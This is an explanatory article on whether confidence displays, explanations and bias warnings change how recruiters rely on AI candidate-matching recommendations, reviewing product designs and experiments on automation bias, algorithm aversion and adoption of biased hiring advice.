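# Do confidence displays, explanations and bias warnings change how recruiters rely on AI recommendations?

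## What does a recruiter see, and what does it mean to rely on it?

Candidate-matching software compares a job application with the requirements of a vacancy and shows the recruiter a rating of the fit. Employers use it mainly at the first stage of hiring, when a single vacancy may draw hundreds of applications. The makers usually let the recruiter decide who gets an interview, and the recruiter can follow the rating or go against it. The software also shows reasons for the rating, and sometimes a confidence figure or a warning about bias. Whether these additions improve hiring depends mainly on whether recruiters follow the tool more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

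### One applicant's screen

One example is Talent Matching, a feature of Greenhouse's recruiting software. Before the software rates anyone, the hiring team lists the skills, experience and job titles that the job calls for, and sets how much each skill should count. Greenhouse calls this list a "calibration", but researchers use that word for how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

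The software then sorts applicants into strong, good, partial and limited matches. A fifth label, "needs manual review", covers people it did not evaluate, for instance because it could not process the résumé or the applicant opted out. The recruiter sees a table of applicants grouped by category.

If the recruiter clicks on an applicant for a payroll job listed under "partial match", a side panel opens. It shows the experience, industries and skills that matched, perhaps with a count such as two skills out of four, and the résumé with matching words highlighted. This is a top-factor explanation, a short list or chart of the features that counted most for or against an applicant. Below it is a button for overriding the match score. The software never advances or rejects anyone by itself, but the recruiter can select several applicants in the table and reject them all at once without opening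 the explanations.

This panel, as Greenhouse describes it, lacks two displays that researchers often test. One is a confidence display, which uses a number, band or phrase to show how likely a particular recommendation is to be right. The other is a bias warning, which says that the tool or the recruiter may favour or disfavour some group. Greenhouse does warn about bias earlier, when a hiring team sets its criteria. The software blocks the team from adding a protected attribute such as gender, and warns the team when a skill could serve as a proxy for one. The recruiter who later judges the payroll applicant may never have seen that warning.

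Other makers present the rating differently. Eightfold gives a score from 0 to 5 in half steps, with a breakdown by skills, work experience and job title. HiredScore, a screening product of the business-software company Workday, grades applicants from A to D. In August, Workday (2026) released an optional update in which a language model checks each required qualification against the résumé, writes an explanation and points to the relevant passages. Greenhouse deliberately avoids single scores, arguing in *Our AI principles* that they hide the reasoning behind a recommendation and can amplify societal biases. That may be so, but a category that puts an applicant at the bottom of a long table still ranks them, and recruiters can use it that way.

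Explanations also vary in form. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023), in *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, showed people the same kind of job match explained as a paragraph of text, as a bar chart of features and as a graph of connections between jobs and candidates. Recruiters liked the fuller text best because it gave them talking points for persuading both the candidate and the company. The study included only two recruiters, so this is only a hint. It is also far from clear that talking points, which help someone defend a match, would help anyone notice a bad one.

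An override here means a final human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Greenhouse's override button only changes the applicant's category. In Hireology's *AI Match*, recruiters can correct the software on each criterion, changing "found" to "missing" or the reverse. But a recruiter who interviews a "limited match" has overridden the tool without touching any button, so a log of button presses can miss many overrides. Practice probably differs between employers too, because Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide* leaves each customer to decide when staff may override a score and how they should document it.

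### A fit score of 62 and a 62% chance of being right

These two are easy to confuse in the recruiting software described in Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review*. The employer writes criteria for the job, and the AI marks each one as met, not met or undecided. Recruiters can click to see its reasoning. An optional column shows the percentage of criteria each applicant meets, and recruiters can sort by it. An applicant who meets five of eight criteria gets about 62%.

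That percentage is a fit score. It measures how well a résumé matches the employer's list, not whether the AI read the résumé correctly or whether a recommendation to interview or reject would be right. Suppose an employer interviews anyone who meets at least seven of the eight criteria. An applicant who scores 62 falls clearly short, and if the résumé is unambiguous, "reject" might have a 97% chance of being right under that rule. A second applicant scores 88, with seven criteria met, but the evidence for the seventh is one vague line about managing a team. "Interview" might have little more than a 50% chance of being right. A recruiter who reads 62 and 88 as probabilities of being right will trust the second recommendation more than the first, even though the first is much more likely to be right.

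The same goes for ratings in words. ADP, the payroll and HR company, rates résumés from "excellent match" to "low match" by combining three sub-scores for how closely their experience, roles and skills match the job description, according to its *Profile Relevance FAQ’s* (2026). According to Workday's *Concept* page on candidate skills matching, dated June 2023, its system displays either "Low" or "Unable to Score" when the application is in a language other than English, contains too little skills data or is in an unsupported file format. A recruiter who sees "Low" therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether the applicant lacks the skills or the software was unable to assess them.

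Even a score labelled "confidence" may not measure how likely a hiring recommendation is to be right. interviewstream, which makes video-interview software, attaches a confidence score out of 100 to its AI summaries of interviews. The score reflects how faithfully the summary matches what the candidate said, based on overlap in wording, key concepts, factual consistency and gaps. An accurate summary of a terrible answer can therefore score highly. The score is useful for judging the summary, but it doesn't give the probability that hiring or rejecting the person would be right.

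Stated accuracy, by contrast, is the share of all a tool's recommendations that are said to be correct. A tool with a stated accuracy of 80% may have very high confidence in its recommendation about one applicant and very low confidence about the next, and only a confidence display would show the recruiter the difference.

### Four outcomes when the recruiter and the tool disagree

To rely on a tool is to let its advice shape what you do. The cleanest way to observe this is in two steps. A person judges a case alone, then sees the recommendation, then makes a final decision. When the first judgement and the recommendation differ, and one of them is right, four things can happen. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set them out following earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, under slightly different names:

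- **Correct switch:** the person was wrong, the tool is right, and the person changes to the tool's answer.
- **Incorrect hold:** the person was wrong, the tool is right, and the person sticks with the first answer.
- **Incorrect switch:** the person was right, the tool is wrong, and the person changes to the tool's answer.
- **Correct hold:** the person was right, the tool is wrong, and the person sticks with the first answer.

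Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right (a correct switch) and overriding it when it is wrong (a correct hold). Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation (an incorrect switch), and underreliance means rejecting a right one (an incorrect hold).

Two ratios summarise the counts. Relative AI reliance is the number of correct switches divided by the number of cases where only the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is the number of correct holds divided by the number of cases where only the person was right. A perfectly discerning person would score 1 on both. Both ratios are needed to judge a display, because someone who always follows the tool scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

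This scheme leaves out cases where the recruiter's first judgement matches the recommendation, because those cases can't show whether the recruiter relied on the tool. If a recruiter wants to interview an applicant and the tool also recommends an interview, a final decision to interview looks the same whether the recruiter relied on the tool or ignored it.

### A hundred yes/no calls

Suppose a recruiter and an AI tool each decide whether to interview the same 100 applicants. Both are right in 60 cases, only the tool is right in 20, only the recruiter is right in 10, and both are wrong in 10. Since each decision is yes or no, they disagree only in the 30 cases where exactly one of them is right.

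Out of 100 decisions, a recruiter who always follows the tool gets 80 right, and one who never follows it gets 70. A recruiter with perfect discernment would get 90, because neither the recruiter nor the tool has the right answer for the other 10. These totals are joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with the tool's help.

Now suppose the recruiter follows the tool in half of the disagreements, with no sense of when it is right. That gives 10 correct switches, 5 correct holds and a joint accuracy of 75. The employer then adds a new display, such as a confident-looking badge, and the recruiter follows the tool in 80% of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. Joint accuracy rises to 78, but incorrect switches also rise, from 5 to 8. The last column of the table covers a hypothetical display that helps the recruiter tell good recommendations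 from bad ones.

| | Follows 50%, blindly | Follows 80%, blindly | Follows with discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct switches (of 20) | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Incorrect holds (of 20) | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Incorrect switches (of 10) | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Correct holds (of 10) | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 75 | 78 | 84 |
| Final decisions that match the tool (of 100) | 85 | 94 | 88 |

The badge produced three more correct decisions without making the recruiter any better at telling when the tool was right. If the recruiter follows the tool in a fraction *f* of disagreements regardless of who is right, relative AI reliance is *f* and relative self-reliance is 1 − *f*, so the two add up to 1. Joint accuracy is then 60 + 20*f* + 10(1 − *f*), or 70 + 10*f*. It rises with *f* only because this tool is right in two out of three of these disagreements. If the 20 and the 10 were swapped, so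 that the recruiter was the better judge, the same badge would lower accuracy from 75 to 72. With the discerning display, both ratios are 0.8. They add up to 1.6, which is possible only if the recruiter follows the tool more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

If recruiters become more accurate after an employer adds a display, that is therefore weak evidence that the display helps them think. It may just lead them to follow a tool that is more accurate than they are more often. An employer might be content with that, but it is then hard to see what the human review is for. And when the tool fails on some group of applicants, recruiters who are in the habit of following every recommendation will follow those errors too.

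The tool's overall accuracy is misleading here too. The tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, but in only 20 of the 30 where the recruiter disagrees with it. Following the tool changes the recruiter's decision only in those 30 cases.

### Measuring reliance in practice

Not all researchers count this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions across many fields. Sixteen reported how accurate the final decisions were, eight reported how often decisions agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched their decisions after seeing its advice. None of these figures alone shows whether people followed the right advice. In the table above, the badge has the highest agreement, but the discerning display has the highest accuracy.

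Studies also define overreliance differently. Ten of the 22 count every final decision that follows wrong advice, even when the person would have made the same mistake alone. Another ten use the stricter scheme and look only at disagreements. The two counts can differ widely. In the hundred calls, the broad definition counts 15 of the tool's 20 errors as overreliance for the recruiter who follows it half the time, but the tool caused only 5 of those mistakes. An overreliance rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the study used.

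The two-step method, which 20 of the 22 studies used, also has weaknesses. von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people online to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, first alone and then with AI advice. They noticed that advice in earlier rounds could influence people's first judgements in later ones, so the baseline was not fully independent of the AI. Recruiters using hiring software may not make a first judgement alone. Greenhouse's table, for example, shows them the match category before they open the résumé. Researchers can instead randomly give some recruiters the recommendation and others none, which reveals the tool's average effect but not which individual decisions it changed.

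It is also often unclear what counts as "right", because employers rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have performed. Experimenters can avoid this problem by writing résumés that clearly meet or miss the requirements, but this makes the task less realistic. ADP sets no cut-off for its ratings, so somebody has to decide whether interviewing a "fair match" counts as following the tool. 20 of the 22 studies used novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers, who may behave quite differently from a recruiter with a hiring manager waiting for a shortlist.

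Trust questionnaires do not measure reliance directly, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them, and can depend on one they distrust because they have little choice. Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 recruiters and HR professionals for *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*. Some doubted the accuracy of the data behind AI matches and felt they had too little control over the results. Similarly, two who were less enthusiastic about software for finding candidates still used it to look up contact details and learn the vocabulary of unfamiliar jobs. A trust score would not have shown what they did when the software recommended somebody.

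### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Researchers often explain why people follow a tool by pointing to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without looking for contrary information or taking it into account. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s in research on automated aids in aircraft cockpits. They distinguished acting on a wrong instruction from missing a problem because the system raised no alert. Recruiters can make both kinds of mistake, by advancing a weak applicant labelled "strong match" or by never opening the file of a good one labelled "limited match".

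Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the advice is good. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave it this name in 2015, after experiments in which people forecast outcomes such as how well business-school students would do. Participants who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, including errors, were less willing to bet on it than participants who had not, even though the model outperformed the human forecasters. The original finding was about people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes, which is narrower than a general dislike of algorithms.

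Both terms describe a person's tendency, whereas overreliance and underreliance describe how a decision turned out. A recruiter who reads a résumé closely and weighs the tool's reasons may still follow a wrong recommendation, which is overreliance without automation bias. To show automation bias, a researcher needs evidence about how the recruiter checked the recommendation, such as whether they opened the résumé before deciding.

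## How often do people adopt a wrong or biased hiring recommendation?

The rate varies widely between experiments. In one, about 90% of the time, online participants gave most of the interview places to whichever racial group the tool favoured. In another, HR and banking professionals chose the applicant with a much better AI grade only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Both findings are probably sound, but they come from very different tasks and measures.

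It also matters whether a recommendation is wrong or merely biased. A wrong recommendation ranks a weaker applicant above a stronger one, and a careful recruiter may notice this by reading the résumés. A tool that always favours white applicants when candidates are equally qualified may never make that mistake. Its bias shows only across many decisions, so a recruiter can check each one carefully and still reproduce it.

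### Four good résumés and three places

The 90% figure comes from *No Thoughts Just AI* by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025). They recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept data from 528. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three applicants to interview. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on which comparison the participant was in. All the main applicants were men. The researchers signalled race through names and memberships, such as holding office in an Asian student union.

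To check attention, the fifth résumé belonged to someone clearly unqualified. The researchers dropped 345 scenarios in which a participant picked this person. They dropped another 429 because the first wave of participants had seen some recommendations in the wrong proportions, which left 1,526 scenarios.

Each participant completed four scenarios. The first had no AI advice, and the other three came with simulated AI recommendations in random order. A neutral tool recommended one white and one non-white applicant. A severely biased tool recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased tool favoured white applicants at the rates researchers found when three language models screened the résumés, or favoured non-white applicants at those same rates. Eight of the occupations were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and eight were low-status, such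 as housekeeper.

The table shows the estimated probability that a participant picked two white applicants and one non-white applicant, rather than the reverse.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | .493 | .414 |
| Neutral | .488 | .537 |
| Moderately pro-white | .750 | .704 |
| Severely pro-white | .904 | .848 |
| Moderately pro-non-white | .250 | .227 |
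| Severely pro-non-white | .093 | .138 |

The 90% figure measures this probability. Once the unqualified applicant is excluded, filling three places from two white and two non-white applicants always gives one group two places and the other group one. Someone who ignored the tool would still give two places to the group the tool favored about half of the time, so 90% should be compared with 49% rather than zero.

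We can roughly allow for this by assuming that the advice determines some share of decisions and that people make the rest as they would have without it. If a fraction *b* make the favoured choice without advice and a fraction *r* make it with advice, that share is (*r* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). For high-status jobs and a severely pro-white tool, it is (0.904 − 0.493)/(1 − 0.493), or 81%. It is also 81% when the tool severely favours non-white applicants. For low-status jobs, the shares are 74% and 67% respectively. These effects are still very large, and the formula may understate them because it ignores anyone who reacts against the advice.

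The probabilities in the table imply that, for high-status jobs without AI, each qualified applicant had about a 75% chance of getting an interview, whatever their race. With the severely pro-white tool, a white applicant's chance rose to about 95% and a non-white applicant's fell to about 55%.

Press claims that recruiters follow AI 90% of the time overstate this result. The participants were not a sample of recruiters. When asked about their hiring and managing experience, 39% said they had a little, which was the most common answer. More importantly, the four main applicants were about equally qualified, so following the tool didn't mean choosing a weaker one. The researchers had chosen work histories that other online participants rated as similar (though each history got only about five ratings), and the tool never recommended the unqualified applicant. The experiment therefore can't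 show how often people would interview a bad applicant because a tool recommended one.

Participants also could not select equal numbers from each group, and picking two white men and one Black man for a single job looks unremarkable. To resist the recommendation, a participant would have had to notice that the tool had recommended both applicants of one race and neither of the other, and to care about it. Participants had four minutes to do this and were paid a flat fee.

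The result still matters because employers often have to choose between applicants who are hard to tell apart, and the experiment suggests that those choices will be almost as biased as the tool's recommendations. When the tool was moderately biased, participants' overall rate of favouring white applicants did not differ significantly from the tool's. Wilson and colleagues interpret this as very close adherence to the tool, although similar overall rates don't prove that participants agreed with it case by case. Recruiters might not have done better, since hiring experience did not help to predict people's decisions in an exploratory analysis.

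The scenario without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with it. That can't explain the gap between .904 and .093, since both figures came from later scenarios.

### A test of unconscious associations beforehand

Wilson and colleagues also had every participant take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, white faces share a key with high-status words, and when the pairing is reversed. Many employers use such tests in unconscious-bias training. Some participants, chosen at random, took the test before screening résumés, and the others took it afterwards.

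The researchers report that taking the test before screening résumés can raise the selection of applicants who don't fit the stereotype for a job by 13%, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. They found a significant interaction between task order and job status (*p* = .006). People who screened résumés first favoured white applicants more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones, and this gap was smaller or reversed among people who took the test first. In the Black and Hispanic comparisons, the change came from a rise of about 13% in preference for the non-white applicants in high-status jobs. In the Asian comparison, it came from a similar fall in preference for Asian applicants in low-status jobs.

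However, none of the pairwise comparisons was significant. Task order seems to have changed how people matched race to status, but we can't tell from the data which applicants gained in which jobs. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the test can make people more resilient to biased recommendations, which seems too strong. The interaction they found is between task order and job status across all the scenarios, including the one with no AI. They report no significant effect of task order on how closely people followed the tool. Participants' test scores did not predict their decisions, so any benefit may come from being reminded of stereotypes rather than from anything the test reveals about the person.

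### Professionals who mostly went their own way

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with people who hire or lend for a living, and got a very different result (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to serve as job applicants, and asked them to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They then trained two models to predict who would do well. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

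In the summer of 2023 the researchers recruited 1,411 professionals, half from HR and half from banking, and randomly gave each the fair model, the generic model or no AI. The HR professionals hired one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how many sums one of their hires had completed. Those with a model saw its grade next to each characteristic and an overall grade at the bottom, so they could see what had counted for and against each applicant. The bankers made similar choices about whom to lend to.

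Unlike Wilson's participants, these professionals could lose money by ignoring good advice, but they still mostly ignored it. They chose the applicant with the higher overall grade only about 55% of the time, even when the two grades were two steps apart. By the same rough formula, with 50% as the baseline, the advice determined about 10% of those decisions.

The professionals in the EU Policy Lab's study followed the fair and the generic AI models equally often, and they followed neither of them much. The Lab, which is part of the Joint Research Centre, published two summaries. *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were "just as likely" to follow the advice whether or not the AI was programmed for fairness. Readers who see only the later summary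 could wrongly conclude that the professionals often followed the advice.

The AI had little influence, but it was enough to change who got chosen. After allowing for the applicants' characteristics, the researchers found that a better grade from the AI still raised an applicant's chances. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into a preference for men. The generic model also made them less likely to choose Italians. A weak influence can have this effect if it is consistent. The generic model marked men up in every pair of a man and a woman, while the professionals' disagreements with it went in many directions.

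The researchers had warned participants who used the generic model that it took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These participants still followed it as often as others followed the fair model, and the two groups rated their models as equally fair. But every user of the generic model saw the warning, so there is no way to tell how they would have behaved without it.

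The longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), shows that HR professionals would have hired better performers if they had always followed the AI's advice. Without AI, the people they hired had done 59.1 sums on average, no better than if they had chosen at random. With either model, the average was 59.9. It would have been 64.8 if they had always followed the generic model and 61.2 if they had always followed the fair model.

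Participants in the hiring task had little to gain from the fair model, whose picks solved barely more sums than the average applicant, who solved 61. They had more to gain from the generic model, but the difference was worth only about 85 cents to the participant. Both models may also look better here than they would on new applicants, because the researchers kept no separate data to test them on.

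Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The low uptake fits that description, but the experiment had no human adviser to compare the AI with, so the professionals may have been just as reluctant to take a colleague's advice. They got no feedback on whether the AI was right, and some of the 13 whom the researchers later interviewed doubted that software could grade an interview at all. The researchers had also asked everyone beforehand which characteristics they valued and then showed them a table of their own preferences, which may well have encouraged them to apply their own criteria.

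In the experiment, participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they hadn't, which is another reason to be careful with questionnaires about trust.

### One applicant is clearly worse

In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) tested plainly wrong advice from both a human and an algorithm. Their 694 participants were professionals in France who took part in hiring, and half had at least three years of hiring experience. Each read an advertisement for an HR manager and two short résumés. One résumé matched the job exactly, and the other was weaker in work experience, education, languages and management skills. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive no advice, or right or wrong advice from either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm.

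Without advice, 35.8% of the professionals ranked the unsuitable applicant first. With wrong advice from the human expert, the share was hardly different, at 40%, but with wrong advice from the algorithm it was 55.4%. More than a third would probably have chosen the worse applicant anyway, so the algorithm's advice added about 20 percentage points. Under the formula used above, it determined about 31% of decisions.

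Correct advice from the algorithm had a much smaller effect than wrong advice. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's group sizes and totals imply that about 68% of participants ranked the suitable applicant first after correct advice, compared with 64% without any advice. In the scores that participants gave the two résumés, the researchers found a clear effect of wrong advice from the algorithm but no significant benefit from correct advice.

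If these percentages held in practice, the tool would have to be right about 83% of the time for recruiters to be as accurate as they were without it, so a tool that is right most of the time could still make their decisions worse. The 83% figure is very uncertain, since each percentage comes from only about 140 people making one decision, and recruiters who use a tool every day might learn when to ignore it.

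Participants followed the algorithm more than the human expert, even though they rated the expert's advice as more trustworthy by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale, including when the advice was wrong. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux call this paradoxical. They note that following faulty advice is typical of automation bias, but that participants may instead have wrongly concluded that the algorithm had detected something in the résumé that they had missed.

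The format of the advice may also be part of the explanation. The human expert's recommendation came as excerpts from a phone conversation. The algorithm, which a fictional start-up described as using the latest machine learning, ranked applicants by a matching rate. Participants may have responded to the rate or the description rather than to the advice coming from a machine.

Among participants who saw wrong advice from the algorithm, those with more experience screening applications were somewhat more likely to follow it, as were those who thought their own judgement was better than the algorithm's. Conscientious people were less likely to follow it. The researchers found these patterns while exploring the data rather than testing a prediction, so the findings need repeating before anyone relies on them.

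### Correcting scores without seeing the bias

People can also correct some of a tool's output without realising that it is biased. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, asked 260 German speakers to help choose applicants for two technology jobs. Almost half of the participants were students, and 78.5% had no experience in human resources. For each job, they saw the photographs, names, ages and brief work histories of eight men, each with a fit score from 0 to 100% that participants could change with a slider.

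The researchers built the profiles in equally qualified pairs. In the unbiased version, both members of a pair got nearly the same score. In the biased version, two Turkish applicants scored 10% lower than their German counterparts, and no Turkish applicant reached the final shortlist of two.

Participants changed the scores more in the biased version and were more often dissatisfied with the shortlist. Both differences were small. The version of the tool explained less than 2% of the variation in how much people changed the scores. Averaged over both versions, participants raised the Turkish applicants' scores and lowered the Germans', so some of their editing may have been unrelated to the bias the researchers had built in.

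When the researchers asked whether the tool had favoured German applicants, about 60% of users of the biased version did not report it. Those who had edited more were more likely to notice. Editing may have made them compare qualifications, or they may have edited because they had already noticed something, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A participant could also help one applicant by correcting a score that looked oddly low, without connecting it to the applicant's background or questioning the tool.

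In this experiment, the researchers had fixed the shortlist in advance, so participants' corrections did not change it, although participants believed they did. Wanting a different shortlist is also a weaker form of resistance than overriding one. The results therefore show some resistance to biased advice, but not how many Turkish applicants would have got an interview because of that resistance.

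### Do people follow advice that fits their prejudices?

Human review may fail to correct biased advice because people accept it when they share the bias and reject it when they don't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) call this selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. According to Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's summary, participants did not follow algorithms indiscriminately, but they were more likely to rely on a negative assessment when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. These were public-sector decisions, not hiring decisions, but if recruiters behave the same way, their review would remove bias only where they disagree with it and would give the least protection to applicants from negatively stereotyped groups.

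The hiring evidence for this is weak. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach compared three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with how much participants edited the scores in each of the two jobs. Only one of the six correlations was significant (*r* = −0.156), which they interpret as showing that people with warmer feelings towards Turkish people relied less on the tool. A correlation that size accounts for about 2% of the variation, and with six tests, one significant result could easily be due to chance. The measure of reliance also counted every change to every applicant's score, in either direction, so it is a poor test of whether people accepted the low scores of Turkish applicants in particular. Participants with more negative attitudes were less likely to notice the bias, which is clearer evidence in the expected direction.

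In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices. Those who said they preferred women, for instance, chose more of them. But the models seem to have shifted people with different preferences by similar amounts. Under selective adherence, the generic model would mainly have moved people who already preferred men or Germans, so preferences would have affected choices more with the model than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues found no consistent change of that kind.

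The results by type of decision-maker are harder to interpret. The generic model, which favoured men, had more effect on men than on women. The report contradicts itself on nationality. It states in one place that the model's bias against Italians had more effect on Italian participants, and in another that it had more effect on Germans. Only a greater effect on Germans would support selective adherence.

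Wilson's experiment allows a more direct comparison because the researchers reversed the bias. For high-status jobs, participants followed the advice in about 81% of decisions, whether it favoured white applicants, as the American stereotype does, or non-white applicants. For low-status jobs, they followed advice that went against the stereotype slightly more often than advice that matched it (74% compared with 67%). Neither their beliefs about race and status nor their association-test scores helped predict their decisions.

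There was a hint of the opposite pattern among participants who said the recommendations were not important to them. Severe bias that matched the stereotype changed their decisions by only 4% on average, while severe bias against the stereotype changed them by 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people find the familiar kind of bias easier to spot. This is another exploratory finding, but it is plausible, because someone who has often heard that algorithms discriminate against Black applicants may be on guard only against that bias.

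In the evidence so far, people adopted biased recommendations even when they had no obvious wish to discriminate. Prejudice may still make a difference. People tend to understate their prejudices in surveys, and online participants who suspect that a study is about race may behave better than they would at work.

### Why the results differ so much

The table shows the formula applied to the experiments that have a usable baseline. The last column is the share of decisions that the advice would have had to determine to produce each experiment's result.

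| Advice | Made the favoured choice without advice | Made it with advice | Share settled by advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely pro-white, high-status jobs (Wilson and colleagues) | 49% | 90% | 81% |
| Wrong, from an algorithm (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux) | 36% | 55% | 31% |
| Much better AI grade (Gaudeul and colleagues) | 50% (chance) | 55% | 10% |
| Wrong, from a human expert (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux) | 36% | 40% | 7% |

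These rows are only roughly comparable. The Joint Research Centre figure, for example, covers good advice as well as bad. It may also include cases where the professionals would have preferred the better-graded applicant anyway, which would make the AI's real influence even smaller.

Professional experience may well matter, but these studies can't show how much because none compared recruiters and laypeople on the same task. In the first and third rows, professionals resisted the recommendations and members of the public followed them. But Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's participants were also professionals, and the more experienced ones followed the wrong algorithm more. In the German experiment, the participants who corrected scores were mostly laypeople.

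Whether people could find the right answer probably matters more. In Wilson's scenarios, any of the qualified applicants would do, so there was no right answer to find and the recommendation was a convenient way to break a tie. In the German experiment, participants could see on one page that one of two equally qualified men had a lower score, and they made somewhat more corrections. The French professionals could find the better applicant by checking the résumés against the advertisement, but more than a third failed to do so even without advice, so the answer was less obvious to them than to the researchers. People who are unsure of their own judgement have some reason to defer to a tool.

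The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study don't fit this explanation well. They had no good way to tell from a person's age, income and education how many sums that person would complete, and they chose no better than chance. If the explanation held, they should have relied heavily on the AI. But they probably didn't feel unsure. They rated themselves as fairly confident in their choices, had just written down their own criteria, and never found out how their hires had performed. People's reliance on the AI may depend more on how good they believe their judgement is than on how good it actually is.

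The experiments also differed in time pressure, pay and the form of the advice, and none varied these one at a time. Other hiring experiments have varied a single feature, such as the quality of the tool in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters or the explanation in experiments at Regensburg.

When several hundred people apply for one job, many are likely to be clearly unqualified, and a recruiter who opens their files has a fair chance of catching a wrong recommendation. But dozens of applicants near the cut-off may be hard to tell apart. A biased tool can decide most of those cases, and a recruiter who looks at any one of them will find nothing wrong.

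## Does a tool described as more accurate make recruiters less attentive?

A tool described as more accurate may make recruiters less attentive, but the best-known evidence for this is weaker than its reputation. In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters tools of different quality and told them how accurate each one was. Recruiters spent about 30 seconds on each application with a tool described as 75% accurate, and about 19 seconds with one described as 85% accurate, but the two groups made about equally good decisions. Recruiters with no tool took about 20 seconds, so the better tool barely reduced attention compared with having no tool.

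### When checking is worth the effort

Dell'Acqua starts from a simple model. Suppose half of all applicants are good enough to interview. For each one, the tool gives a signal *s* between 0 and 1, which tends to be high for good applicants and low for poor ones. A number *a* sets how precise the signal is. At *a* = 1 it is pure noise, and as *a* grows, good applicants' signals crowd towards 1 and poor applicants' towards 0. (The probability density of *s* is *a* × *s*^(*a* − 1) for a good applicant and *a* × (1 − *s*)^(*a* − 1) for a poor one.)

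The recruiter uses the signal to work out the probability that the applicant is good, which is *s*^(*a* − 1) divided by the sum of *s*^(*a* − 1) and (1 − *s*)^(*a* − 1). A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one is worth 0. The recruiter can either follow the signal or make an effort, which subtracts *C* from that value but reveals whether the applicant is good. Effort always yields 1 − *C*, so it is better than following the signal only when the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Outside that range, the recruiter is sure enough to follow the signal.

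If *C* = 0.2 and the tool has *a* = 2, the probability equals the signal, so the recruiter checks everyone whose signal is between 0.2 and 0.8. Good applicants lose out only if their signal is below 0.2, which at this precision is true of 0.2², or 4%, of them. The same share of poor applicants get through because their signal is above 0.8, so the recruiter and the tool together are right 96% of the time.

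More generally, the tool alone is right with probability 1 − 0.5^*a*. The recruiter checks signals between 1 − *t* and *t*, where *t*/(1 − *t*) = (0.8/0.2)^(1/(*a* − 1)) = 4^(1/(*a* − 1)). Joint accuracy is 1 − (1 − *t*)^*a*.

| Precision (*a*) | Tool alone is right | Applicants the recruiter checks | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 64.6% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% |
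| 4 | 93.8% | 12% | 97.8% |

As the tool becomes more accurate, joint accuracy falls and then rises again. The recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless tool, because they check every candidate, or with a perfect tool, because it is always right. Between these extremes, the recruiter sometimes trusts a wrong signal. With these numbers, joint accuracy is lowest, at about 95.6%, when the tool is right about 80% of the time.

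The dip is small, and it doesn't make the recruiter worse off. If we subtract 0.2 for every applicant checked, the recruiter's average payoff rises steadily down the table, from 0.81 to 0.95. A more precise tool is a problem only for an employer who cares about accuracy and ignores the recruiter's effort.

Dell'Acqua's model also assumes that effort always finds the truth. He acknowledges that this is unrealistic, and expects that in a more realistic version joint accuracy would still dip but would end up higher with an excellent tool than with a useless one. His own recruiters were right only 72% of the time without a tool, and if checking is that unreliable, skipping it reduces accuracy much less.

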